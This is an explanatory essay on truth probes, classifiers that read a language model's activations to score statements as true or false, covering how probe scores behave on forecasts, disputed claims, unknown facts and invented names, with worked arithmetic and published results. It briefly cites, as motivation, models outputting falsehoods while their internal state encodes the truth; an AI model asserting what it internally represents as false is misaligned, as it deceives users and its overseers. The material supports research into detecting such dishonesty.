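# How truth probes score claims about the future, disputed claims and claims the model knows nothing about

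## What a truth probe measures, and the claims that have no answer for it

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state while the model processes a statement, and scores the statement as true or false. Researchers build truth probes because a model can output a falsehood even when its internal state encodes the correct answer. They train nearly all probes on settled facts, such as which country a city is in. They would also like to use probes on forecasts, political controversies and obscure facts that may be missing from the model's training data, but it is much less clear what the score means for such claims.

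### From activations to a score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then changes those numbers in a series of processing steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models with 32 layers each and 4,096 numbers in every activation. In these models, an activation can draw only on its own token and the tokens before it, so in "The earth is round", only the activation for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. Most probes therefore read the activation for the last word or the closing full stop.

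Training a probe starts with labelled statements. Azaria and Mitchell made most of theirs from tables of facts. They took the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from the row for hydrogen, and made a false version by replacing 1 with 34, a value from another row. For general science, they had ChatGPT write well-known facts and their opposites, which two people then checked. They removed the 48 facts that at least one checker questioned. The training data therefore contained nothing contestable, and later datasets are even stricter.

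The researcher then runs every statement through the language model, records one activation h for each, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from h alone. The classifier never sees the text. In a linear probe it consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b:

score = w·h + b

The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight in w and adding up the results. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), usually converts the raw score to a value between 0 and 1, so that a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative ones approach 0. If activations had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the raw score would be (1.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid would turn into about 0.82. The weights w form an arrow in the space of activations, called the truth direction, and the score measures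 how far along the arrow a statement lies.

There are several ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the squashed scores are as close as possible to the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simpler method in *The Geometry of Truth*. They averaged the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones, then subtracted the false average from the true one. Whichever method we use, the formula gives a number for any activation, including the activation for a recipe or a line of nonsense.

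Linear probes existed before they were used to measure truth; *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for a truth direction without labels, by requiring that the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labels, and it sorted true from false statements on topics left out of its training with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed, in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, that both kinds of probe did badly on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with cleaner datasets and larger models. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one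 is larger than seventy-four", classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The wording of the sentences cannot explain this, because when *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the transfer with a classifier given only the words, accuracy was 0.49, which is chance.

A model that only predicts text might contain such a direction because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, the truth of a sentence affects what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people used to think so. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer toy model in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and later came to separate true from false along a line, because doing so improved its predictions.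 If real models acquire the direction for the same reason, it may not track truth where the text doesn't consistently indicate what is true.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims without a usable answer differ in what they lack.

The claim "Climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050" is unsettled, because nobody can check it yet and so nobody can label it true or false for a probe. This holds whether or not a claim about the future is already true or false today, which philosophers have long debated.

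A disputed claim has no true-or-false label that everyone would accept. Informed people disagree about "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase," and large political groups disagree about "massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election." Disagreement doesn't indicate that the evidence is evenly split, and a disputed claim may well have a definite truth value.

An unknown-answer claim has a truth value, but the model had no chance to learn it. Azaria and Mitchell's example is the population of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. An official could look up the figure, but if it never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess.

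The last kind of claim is about invented things. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) includes the statement "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" in its dataset. Both names are made up, and the statement is labelled "neither", meaning neither true nor false. The city doesn't exist, and the model has no information about it. The model may represent Staakess much as it represents an obscure real town, because it stores little or nothing about either, whereas the person writing the labels knows which one is invented.

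The kinds overlap. The recession claim is disputed as well as unsettled, and so are most interesting forecasts.

### Five readings of the score

Truth probes work reasonably well on settled facts, but people who agree on that still disagree about what the probes detect. There are at least five explanations.

Marks and Tegmark come closest to saying that the score measures truth itself. They conclude that language models of sufficient size linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements. By "truth" they mean factuality, they use only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that such data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". The score cannot measure the truth of a fact that never reached the model, because the probe reads only the model's activations. An experiment in *Believe It or Not* (2025) raises another problem. It used prompts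 and further training to implant facts that conflicted with what a model had learned. Ordinary truth probes then scored the implanted facts as true and the originals as false, although only the model had changed. This leaves a weaker claim, that the score tracks truth where the model has learned it.

Perhaps the most natural alternative is that the score is the model's degree of belief, or credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how sure the model is. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) adopts this reading, calling its classifiers belief probes, and also tests it. Someone who learns that four children are playing in water should become surer that the children are wet, but hearing something unrelated should not change how sure they are. The probes' scores did respond to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often changed them too.

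*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* raises a different objection to reading scores as credences. Training penalises the probe for its scores, not the language model, so the scores reflect what lowers the probe's loss. The method of Burns and colleagues is an extreme case because its loss includes a term that rewards confidence. A probe that outputs 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. At best, a probe trained this way shows which of the two the model treats as more likely.

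Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad speak of support. Write K for everything the model absorbed in training. A statement is true for the model if the support for it given K reaches some threshold, and false if the support for its negation reaches a threshold. If neither does, the statement is neither true nor false for that model. They reject the assumption, built into most probes, that

P(statement | K) = 1 − P(negation | K)

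Any ordinary probability obeys this equation, so their P is better understood as an amount of evidence. Evidence can be close to zero for both a statement and its negation, as it is for Staakess, whereas a credence that is low for the statement must be high for the negation. A single linear score can't represent low evidence for both either, which is much of their argument for a probe with a third label.

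The deflationary reading is that the score measures plausibility, meaning how likely or natural the statement looks as text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues along these lines that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Marks and Tegmark tested the plausibility reading. For their plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned to the text was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because the model rates France the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. A probe trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on negated datasets like this one, while probes trained on true and false statements generalised to them. These results rule out the crudest version of the plausibility reading for settled facts, but leave open whether the score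 mainly measures plausibility when the model has no fact to draw on.

Finally, the score might measure endorsement, meaning that the model treats a claim as correct within the current prompt or role. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) hypothesised that a fixed probe would score the voter-fraud claim as true when the model was prompted to answer as a conservative Republican, and as untrue when it was prompted to answer as a liberal Democrat. Their probes did give politically slanted truth ratings to controversial statements in general. *Not One Belief* (2026) used one frozen probe throughout a conversation and found that the score moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user's next message.

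The findings in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) fit less well. Models played historical figures who accepted claims now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. The models stayed in character, but their internal representation of truth changed little. Even after training on in-character answers, the larger model's scores for such falsehoods rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The role still raised the scores of falsehoods the figure would have believed relative to those of matched falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

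The two role-play studies may not conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues used claims that modern science has settled, and read the activation at the end of the statement. Kozlowski and colleagues used political controversies, and read the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies, where the coming answer probably affects the activation more.

The five readings mostly agree on settled facts, so they are hard to tell apart there. Their proponents rarely spell out what the readings imply for the four kinds of claim above, but most of this follows from the definitions.

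| Reading | Future event | Disputed claim | Real fact never learned | Invented thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth itself | No correct score before the outcome | The correct verdict, whoever objects | The correct verdict | Low, or no correct score |
| Degree of belief | The model's probability for the event | The model's own credence, possibly near 0 or 1 | The base rate for claims of that form | The base rate, or lower |
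| Evidential support | High only if the training text holds strong evidence | Weak for claim and negation, unless the evidence is lopsided | Weak for claim and negation | Weak for claim and negation |
| Plausibility | High if it reads like ordinary text | High for familiar phrasings on either side | High if it sounds natural | Depends on how natural the names look |
| Endorsement in context | The forecast that suits the current role | Changes with the role | High if the prompt vouches for it | High inside a story that contains it |

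Because of base rates, a probe can give a confident-looking score to a claim the model knows almost nothing about. Suppose a model has learned only that Tiztoutine is a town in Africa. Africa has more than fifty countries, so a sensible credence is around 2% for "Tiztoutine is in Niger" and around 98% for "Tiztoutine is not in Niger". An experimenter who expected ignorance to show up as 0.5 would misread both scores.

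Claims about future events don't help much in telling whether a truth probe measures belief or plausibility, because likely events are also the ones people write about as likely. Disputed claims can help distinguish belief from endorsement, but only if the experimenter changes the role the model plays and keeps the claim the same.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Reading a probe's score as a degree of belief requires an account of what would make a pattern of activations a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) offers four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

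Accuracy means that the scores are correct on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If the model has credences, their accuracy should be measured with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which the best policy is to report one's real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which is close to the evidential-support reading. They grant that this is philosophically tenable and perhaps more appealing, but they reject it because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth, and because true beliefs explain a model's successes better than merely reasonable ones.

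Measuring a probe by its accuracy requires claims with known answers, which narrows the test set. It excludes claims about future events, most of philosophy and economics, and any science that is not fully settled, though the researchers admit that these are claims on which they would really like to know what models think. Among the remaining claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe could have learned any of these instead and still scored perfectly.

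Coherence can be tested on more claims because it doesn't require an answer key. A probe's scores should obey the laws of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The weakness of this test is that too many properties other than belief would pass it. A probe that measured whether most Westerners believe a claim would do roughly as well as one that measured whether the model believes it.

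Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work in every subject area. Of the four criteria, this is the one that would justify using a probe trained on statements about capital cities to score forecasts, and the evidence for it is mixed. In some of Marks and Tegmark's results, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false negations of those statements. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity in current models.

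The remaining criterion, use, is that the model draws on the representation to decide what to output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by intervening on a model's activations. They added the truth direction while the model read false Spanish translations, and checked whether it then labeled them true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones, their best probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, which is strong evidence of use. But a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70 in the same test, so a large effect on the output does not show whether a direction represents truth or plausibility. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the second direction scored so high because true and probable text match closely in the translation data.

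Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested all four criteria. They report strong accuracy in large models, reliable effects from steering along the probe's direction, and consistent truth directions across subjects if the training data are diverse, but only moderate coherence. This is a problem for reading scores as credences, because credences differ from other numbers between 0 and 1 mainly in that they obey the laws of probability.

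### Why an unsettled claim need not score 0.5

It is tempting to think that a probe which reads belief should return 0.5 for anything nobody can yet verify. The scoring rules behind Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion show why this is wrong. Take the Brier score, which charges a forecaster (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not, where x is the stated credence. If the event has probability p, the expected charge is

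p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x = p, so the best report is the probability itself. A report of 0.5 is best only when p is 0.5.

These three claims about next year are unsettled: an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike somewhere on Earth, a given fair coin will land heads on its first toss, and a given lottery ticket will win the jackpot. Dozens of such earthquakes happen every year, so a well-informed credence is close to 1 for the earthquake, 0.5 for the coin and almost 0 for the ticket. Giving 0.5 to an event with a 99% chance has an expected squared error of 0.25, against about 0.01 for giving 0.99. If the model has learned anything about earthquakes and lotteries, a probe that gave 0.5 to all three claims would be failing to read the model's beliefs.

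A score of 0.5 can mean different things. For the coin, it would rest on good knowledge of how coins behave. For a claim about which the model has no information, it might rest on nothing. The evidential-support reading captures this difference, but a single credence does not. Suspending judgement is arguably another attitude, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it with a separate third label instead of the middle of a scale. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that the model may not be uncertain at all, and the probe may be unable to tell true from false in that region of activation space. Without calibration, which means checking that scores match how often claims turn out true, nobody can use the score alone to tell these cases apart.

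## How a two-way probe reaches a score when there is no answer

The mean-difference probe is the simplest truth probe, and we can work out a claim's score by hand. The arithmetic shows how a probe can score a claim as true or false with high confidence even when the model has no information about it.

### From two averages to a verdict

Let m₁ be the average activation of the true training statements and m₀ the average activation of the false ones. The truth direction is the difference between them:

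w = m₁ − m₀

The midpoint between the averages, c = (m₁ + m₀)/2, serves as the zero point, so a new statement with activation h gets

score = w·(h − c)

This is the usual linear formula w·h + b, with b = −w·c. A little algebra gives the score a geometric meaning:

w·(h − c) = ½ (|h − m₀|² − |h − m₁|²)

Here |h − m₀| is the distance from the new activation to the false average, and |h − m₁| is its distance to the true average. The score is positive if the activation is closer to the true average and negative if it is closer to the false one. The score does not show whether the activation is near either average.

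The score reflects more than truth because the formula weights each number in the activation by the gap between the two averages at that position, whatever caused the gap. If the true statements in the training set are about better-known cities than the false ones, the direction points partly towards fame, and a new statement scores higher for being about a famous place.

Marks and Tegmark describe a plausible feature of this kind, which they call close association. Beijing and China, for example, are closely associated. In plain sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", true statements tend to have more of this feature than false ones, while in sentences with "is not in" they have less. A probe trained only on the plain sentences could therefore learn to score statements higher for association, or lower if it was trained only on the negated ones.

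### A worked example

In this invented example, an activation has only two coordinates. The first rises with the truth of the statement, as far as the model has learned it, and the second rises with the familiarity of the subject. The true training statements average (2, 1) and the false ones average (−2, −1), so the subjects of the true ones are also somewhat more familiar on average. The direction is (4, 2) and the midpoint is (0, 0).

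Now take a statement about something the model has never met, with an activation of (0, −3). Its truth coordinate is zero, because the model has nothing to go on, and its familiarity is very low. Its score is

(4 × 0) + (2 × −3) = −6

A sigmoid turns −6 into 0.0025, which looks like a confident "false". The whole score comes from unfamiliarity.

If the false training statements had been more familiar than the true ones, with averages of (2, −1) for true and (−2, 1) for false, the direction would have been (4, −2). The same statement would then have scored +6, which the sigmoid converts to 0.9975, a confident "true". The table adds a third probe, trained on equally familiar classes, and more statements.

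| Statement (truth, familiarity) | True statements more familiar | False statements more familiar | Equally familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 |
| (0, −3) | −6 → 0.0025 | +6 → 0.9975 | 0 → 0.5 |
| (0, −6) | −12 → 0.000006 | +12 → 0.999994 | 0 → 0.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 → 0.5 | −8 → 0.0003 | −4 → 0.018 |

Only the third probe gives the unfamiliar statements a middling score, because its direction is perpendicular to familiarity. All three probes could be about equally accurate on settled facts, so a researcher who tests only on those might not be able to tell which one they have trained.

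One way to get closer to the third probe is to train on statements together with their negations. If every pair of names appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, the names are equally familiar in both classes, and that part of the gap disappears. Marks and Tegmark found that adding opposites helped probes generalise. Adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences improved accuracy even on datasets very different from both. But this balancing can't remove a feature that correlates with truth in both forms, such as whether people commonly believe the claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on both forms and still got confident verdicts on many statements about invented things.

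Another common adjustment corrects for the spread of the data. The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹w, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much the activations vary within each class and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, this divides each weight by the variance of its coordinate. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this correction. Marks and Tegmark use it when they test a probe on the kind of data it was trained on. They also prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and both classes have the same spread.

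The correction can help with unfamiliar statements if the training subjects vary widely in fame, but it can make the problem worse if they were carefully chosen to be equally famous. In the earlier example, the direction was (4, 2), and we can assume the truth coordinate has a variance of 1. If the training set mixes famous and obscure subjects, so that familiarity has a variance of 4, the direction becomes (4, 0.5) and the statement at (0, −3) scores −1.5, or 0.18 after the sigmoid. If nearly all the subjects are about equally famous, so that familiarity has a variance of 0.25, the direction becomes (4, 8) and the score falls to −24.

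### Why a strange activation doesn't lower the confidence

One might expect a probe to be less confident about an activation unlike any in its training data. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman explain why ordinary classifiers are not, in *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018). Such a classifier estimates the probability of a label given the input. If true and false statements are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

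P(true | h) = p(h | true) / (p(h | true) + p(h | false))

where p(h | true) is how densely true statements populate the region around h. If both densities are tiny, their ratio can still be enormous, and the ratio is all that matters. The formula also makes the two probabilities add up to 1, even for a statement that is neither true nor false.

In the worked example, suppose the settled statements of each class scatter around their average in a bell curve with a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared distance from (0, −3) is 8 to the false average and 20 to the true one. Only about 2% of falsehoods lie that far from their own average, so the statement fits "false" poorly. It fits "true" worse by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and this ratio produces the score of 0.0025.

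Hechtlinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known dataset of iris flowers. They trained two standard classifiers to tell three species apart by petal and sepal length. Both drew sensible boundaries in the range of measurements where there were flowers. Outside that range, they gave very different answers from each other, each with a probability near 1.

A linear score also has no upper limit. In the table, doubling the unfamiliarity from −3 to −6 doubles the score. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a general result by Hein and colleagues that a large class of neural networks with a linear last layer almost always become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. It proposes adding a class whose score outgrows all the others far from that data. Activations in a real language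 model don't grow without limit, but in the example a distance of 3 is enough to produce a confident score.

Some evidence suggests that activations for different kinds of material lie far apart compared with the gap between right and wrong. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, recorded activations while models answered questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary. The directions that separated correct from incorrect answers also differed between datasets, mostly with a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If moving from trivia to arithmetic shifts activations this much, moving to forecasts or invented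 cities may well too.

### What a score of 0.5 can mean

A score near 0.5 is no easier to interpret than one near 0 or 1, because it may come from a weakness in the probe rather than uncertainty in the model. At the extreme, a probe that has learned nothing has weights of zero and outputs 0.5 for every claim.

In the table, the statement at (−1, 2) also scores exactly 0 with the direction (4, 2). Its truth coordinate leans towards "false", but its subject is very familiar, and the two contributions cancel. A popular myth might produce this pattern. The output is 0.5, the same as for a statement at (0, 0), even though the model has information about the statement and the probe works on ordinary facts.

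*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduces a probe that separates some of these cases. It starts from the observation that only about 60% of people agree that an olive is a fruit, because the boundary of the category is fuzzy. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but in this case because they have seen too few examples.

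Their probe uses a distribution of classifiers compatible with the labelled examples, instead of a single classifier. Near examples with conflicting labels, most of these classifiers output about 0.5. Far from any example, some output nearly 0 and others nearly 1, so the average is again about 0.5. The probe reports both the average and how concentrated the outputs are. For "an olive is a fruit" it gave 57% with a concentration of 2.3. For "an olive on a tree is a blicket" it gave 91%, but with a concentration of only 0.49, which is a reason not to take the 91% seriously.

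This measures how much evidence the probe has, not how much the language model has. If true and false statements are mixed in some region, the probe will output a well-supported 0.5 there. That could be because the model has no settled answer for those statements, or because it stores the answer in a different layer.

### What calibration can repair

If a probe is calibrated, about 80% of the statements it gives 0.8 are true. Passing a raw score through a sigmoid doesn't guarantee this, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out. The scale of a mean-difference score is arbitrary. Doubling every activation would also double the direction, so every score would be four times as large. The unfamiliar statement's raw score would go from −6 to −24, and its sigmoid output from 0.0025 to practically zero, even though the activations would contain the same information.

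Researchers usually correct the scores by fitting a curve to labelled statements. Platt scaling replaces σ(s) with σ(a·s + d), where s is the raw score and the researcher chooses a and d to fit the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it to get probabilities from a type of probe that otherwise outputs only distances. Temperature scaling is simpler and divides every score by the same number. Both methods can correct probabilities that are consistently too close to 0 or 1, or too close to 0.5. Platt scaling can also correct a probe that favours one label.

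Neither method changes the order of the statements, as long as a is positive. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured this order as the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Probes for medical facts still ranked statements well when the writing style or specialty changed. On statements from two other medical question sets, the measure fell by 0.12 and 0.21, and rescaling the scores could not reverse either drop. All the statements tested concerned settled medical facts.

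Even when a probe ranks claims correctly, a calibration curve fitted to one set of claims may be wrong for another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others.

Calibration is harder for claims without a settled answer, as the worked example shows. Under the bell-curve assumption, the probe with direction (4, 2) is already perfectly calibrated on settled facts. Among settled statements that score −6, about one in 400 is true, as the sigmoid implies. Suppose there is also a large group of obscure but real facts clustered around (0, −3), half of them true. The probe gives nearly all of them a score close to −6 and a probability close to 0.0025. A curve fitted to the obscure facts would turn −6 into 0.5, but would be badly wrong about settled falsehoods with the same score. No single curve can work for both groups,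 because you can't tell from the score alone which group a statement belongs to.

A researcher could fit a separate curve for each group, but would need labels to do so. Researchers can label obscure facts by looking up the answers and forecasts by waiting for the outcomes, but disputed claims and statements about invented things have no agreed labels.

### Conformal prediction and the middle band

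Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, seems better suited to claims of this sort because it lets a probe abstain. It replaces the single verdict with a prediction set, which contains every label that the method cannot rule out. The user chooses an error level α, and the method guarantees that

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add this step to several two-way probes, with α = 0.1. They set aside about a fifth of their labelled statements for calibration, and they measure how badly a label y fits a score s with a nonconformity score:

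nonconformity = exp(−y·s), where y is +1 for "true" and −1 for "false"

If the score is strongly negative, this is close to zero for "false" and very large for "true". To decide whether a label belongs in the set, the method compares its nonconformity for the new statement with those of the calibration statements under their correct labels:

p = (1 + number of calibration statements with nonconformity at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration statements)

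A label stays in the set if its p is greater than α. If exactly one label stays, it is the verdict. Otherwise the probe abstains, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count as "neither".

Suppose we apply this procedure to the unfamiliar statement, which scored −6, using 100 true and 100 false calibration statements. Sixteen of the false statements score above −6, and none of the true ones scores below it. The procedure compares each label only with calibration statements of the same class, so "false" gets p = 17/101, or about 0.17, and stays in the prediction set, while "true" gets p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and is removed. The prediction set is {false}, so the probe doesn't abstain.

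Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pool the two classes, which makes little difference here. If the truths mirror the falsehoods, with 16 truths scoring below +6, and no falsehood scores above +6, the value is 33/201 for "false" and 1/201 for "true", and the set is still {false}.

By the nonconformity measure, a statement that scores far below every known falsehood is a better example of a falsehood than a typical one is. For the label "false", the nonconformity is exp(s), which shrinks towards zero as the score falls. At a score of −40, far below that of any calibration statement, every calibration statement has a higher nonconformity, so p is 1. A typical falsehood, with a score of −10, has a p of only about 0.5 when compared with its own class.

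The probe can therefore abstain only when a score falls in a middle band. The set includes "false" for every score below one cutoff and "true" for every score above another. With the bell curves of the worked example, the cutoffs are at about −4.3 and +4.3, and the set is empty between them. For a much weaker probe, the cutoffs swap order, and the set contains both labels between them. In the example, a slightly unfamiliar statement at (0, −1) scores −2, so the probe abstains, but the much stranger statements at (0, −3) and (0, −6) score below the band and come out as "false".

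Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret an empty set to mean that a statement is too unusual to classify, and they expect "neither" statements to fall in the band if the probe has captured truth. But with this nonconformity score, a statement falls in the band only if its probe score is close to zero, however unusual its activation is.

Hechtlinger and colleagues criticise conformal methods built on P(label | input) for much the same reason. These methods are most likely to return an empty set when all labels are equally probable, which is when the set should contain all of them. Their method instead uses the densities p(input | label) and drops a label when the input is unlike nearly all examples of that label. In the worked example with α = 0.1, it would keep a label only if the squared distance to that label's average were below about 4.6. The unfamiliar statement, with squared distances of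 8 and 20, would fail both tests, and the empty set would correctly show that the statement is unlike nearly all examples of either label.

A drawback of their method is that it can return several labels for an image, or none. On a benchmark with 1,000 categories of images, one setting included the correct label half the time, but it returned an average of 2.7 labels per image and no labels for a quarter of the images.

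The conformal guarantee requires the calibration statements and the new statement to be exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states as a condition of the standard result. Roughly, this means that the new statement could just as well have been one of the calibration statements. A forecast scored against facts about cities doesn't meet the condition. The guarantee is also an average over all statements, so a probe can satisfy it while being right about nearly every familiar city and wrong about most obscure ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can promise the same coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data.

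Azizian and colleagues tested what happens when the condition fails. They trained probes and set conformal thresholds on six of their datasets, then applied them to the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as correct. On average the probes accepted 25%, but on the worst fifth of the test datasets they accepted 47% or more. A more cautious variant, designed for multiple tasks, lowered the average to 9%, but it recognised only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 56% for the standard method. Every question in that test had a known answer. Neither "true" nor "false" is the correct label for a statement about an invented city, so the guarantee that the prediction set contains the correct label doesn't apply.

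## What two-way probes say about invented places, drugs and words

In theory, a two-way probe with conformal abstention can abstain on an unfamiliar statement only if the statement's score happens to fall in the middle band. In a paper published at EMNLP 2026, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the main direct test of whether this happens in real language models. They wrote thousands of statements about cities, drugs and words that do not exist, then counted how often three kinds of two-way probe classified them as true, classified them as false or abstained.

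### How to invent a city

Each of the three datasets covers one simple relation. City Locations pairs cities with countries, using the 700 most populous cities in a geographical database and 700 randomly chosen ones with at least 30,000 inhabitants. Medical Indications pairs drugs with the conditions they treat, and Word Definitions pairs nouns with their synonyms or categories. False statements use an incorrect pairing, as in "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina." About half the statements in every category contain "not".

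| Dataset | True | False | "Neither" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | 7,252 |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | 6,903 |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

The "neither" statements use names from a Markov chain, a procedure that picks each fragment of a word using only the fragment before it. The procedure first cuts real names into short overlapping groups of letters. "Ability", for example, becomes ab, bi, il, li, it and ty, with markers for the start and end of the word. It then counts how often each group follows each other group:

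P(next group is j | current group is i) = count(i → j) / count(i → any group)

Drawing groups of letters one after another from these probabilities produces names such as Staakess and Soldovadago, which have the letter patterns of real names. The researchers used two-letter groups for countries and three-letter groups for everything else.

The researchers then removed names that were real. Of 500 generated city names, 310 were missing from the geographical database, and 219 of those remained after a web search that also ruled out names one or two letters away from a real city. Similar checks left 138 of 250 countries, 243 of 500 drugs and 131 of 200 diseases, and dictionary checks left 3,305 of 4,000 words. The researchers paired the remaining names at random and put them into the same templates as the real ones, producing statements such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia"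 and "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging."

The drug filters created an unintended difference between real and invented names. A real drug stayed in the dataset only if a medical tagging program recognised its name as a chemical, but an invented drug stayed only if the program did not. Real drugs also had to appear in widely used text collections. The invented names therefore look less like drug names than the real ones do, in addition to being unknown to the model.

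### The models and the probes

The test covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) and Mistral families. Seven were base models, which only continue text, and nine were chat versions, two of them with extra training on biomedical text. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained separate probes on the last token's activation, using only true and false statements.

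The three probes are the mean-difference probe, TTPD and supervised PCA. Bürger and colleagues introduced TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) in 2024 to deal with negation. It finds one direction that predicts whether a statement is true and another that predicts whether it contains "not". A logistic regression then computes the score from the activation's positions along these two directions. Supervised PCA keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, rescales them and runs a logistic regression on the result. All three probes can abstain, which counts as "neither".

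### Confident verdicts in both directions

The probes mostly did not abstain. For invented cities, TTPD returned "false" 98% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 100% of the time in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, but it returned "true" 98% of the time in the chat version. Testing TTPD on real cities did not reveal this problem. It correctly classified 91% of true and 85% of false statements in the base version of Gemma-2-9B, and 86% and 94% in the chat version.

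The table shows the percentage of claims about invented subjects that TTPD classified as true, classified as false or set aside as "neither" in each of six models. Rounding makes some rows add up to 99 or 101.

| Model | Cities (true / false / neither) | Drugs (true / false / neither) | Words (true / false / neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 / 98 / 1 | 2 / 62 / 36 | 41 / 42 / 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 11 / 73 / 16 | 8 / 55 / 36 |
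| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 98 / 2 / 1 | 14 / 34 / 51 | 3 / 58 / 39 |
| Gemma-7B, chat | 90 / 1 / 9 | 45 / 13 / 41 | 17 / 37 / 45 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10 / 88 / 2 | 36 / 14 / 50 | 13 / 49 / 37 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B, chat | 22 / 66 / 12 | 6 / 7 / 87 | 2 / 82 / 17 |

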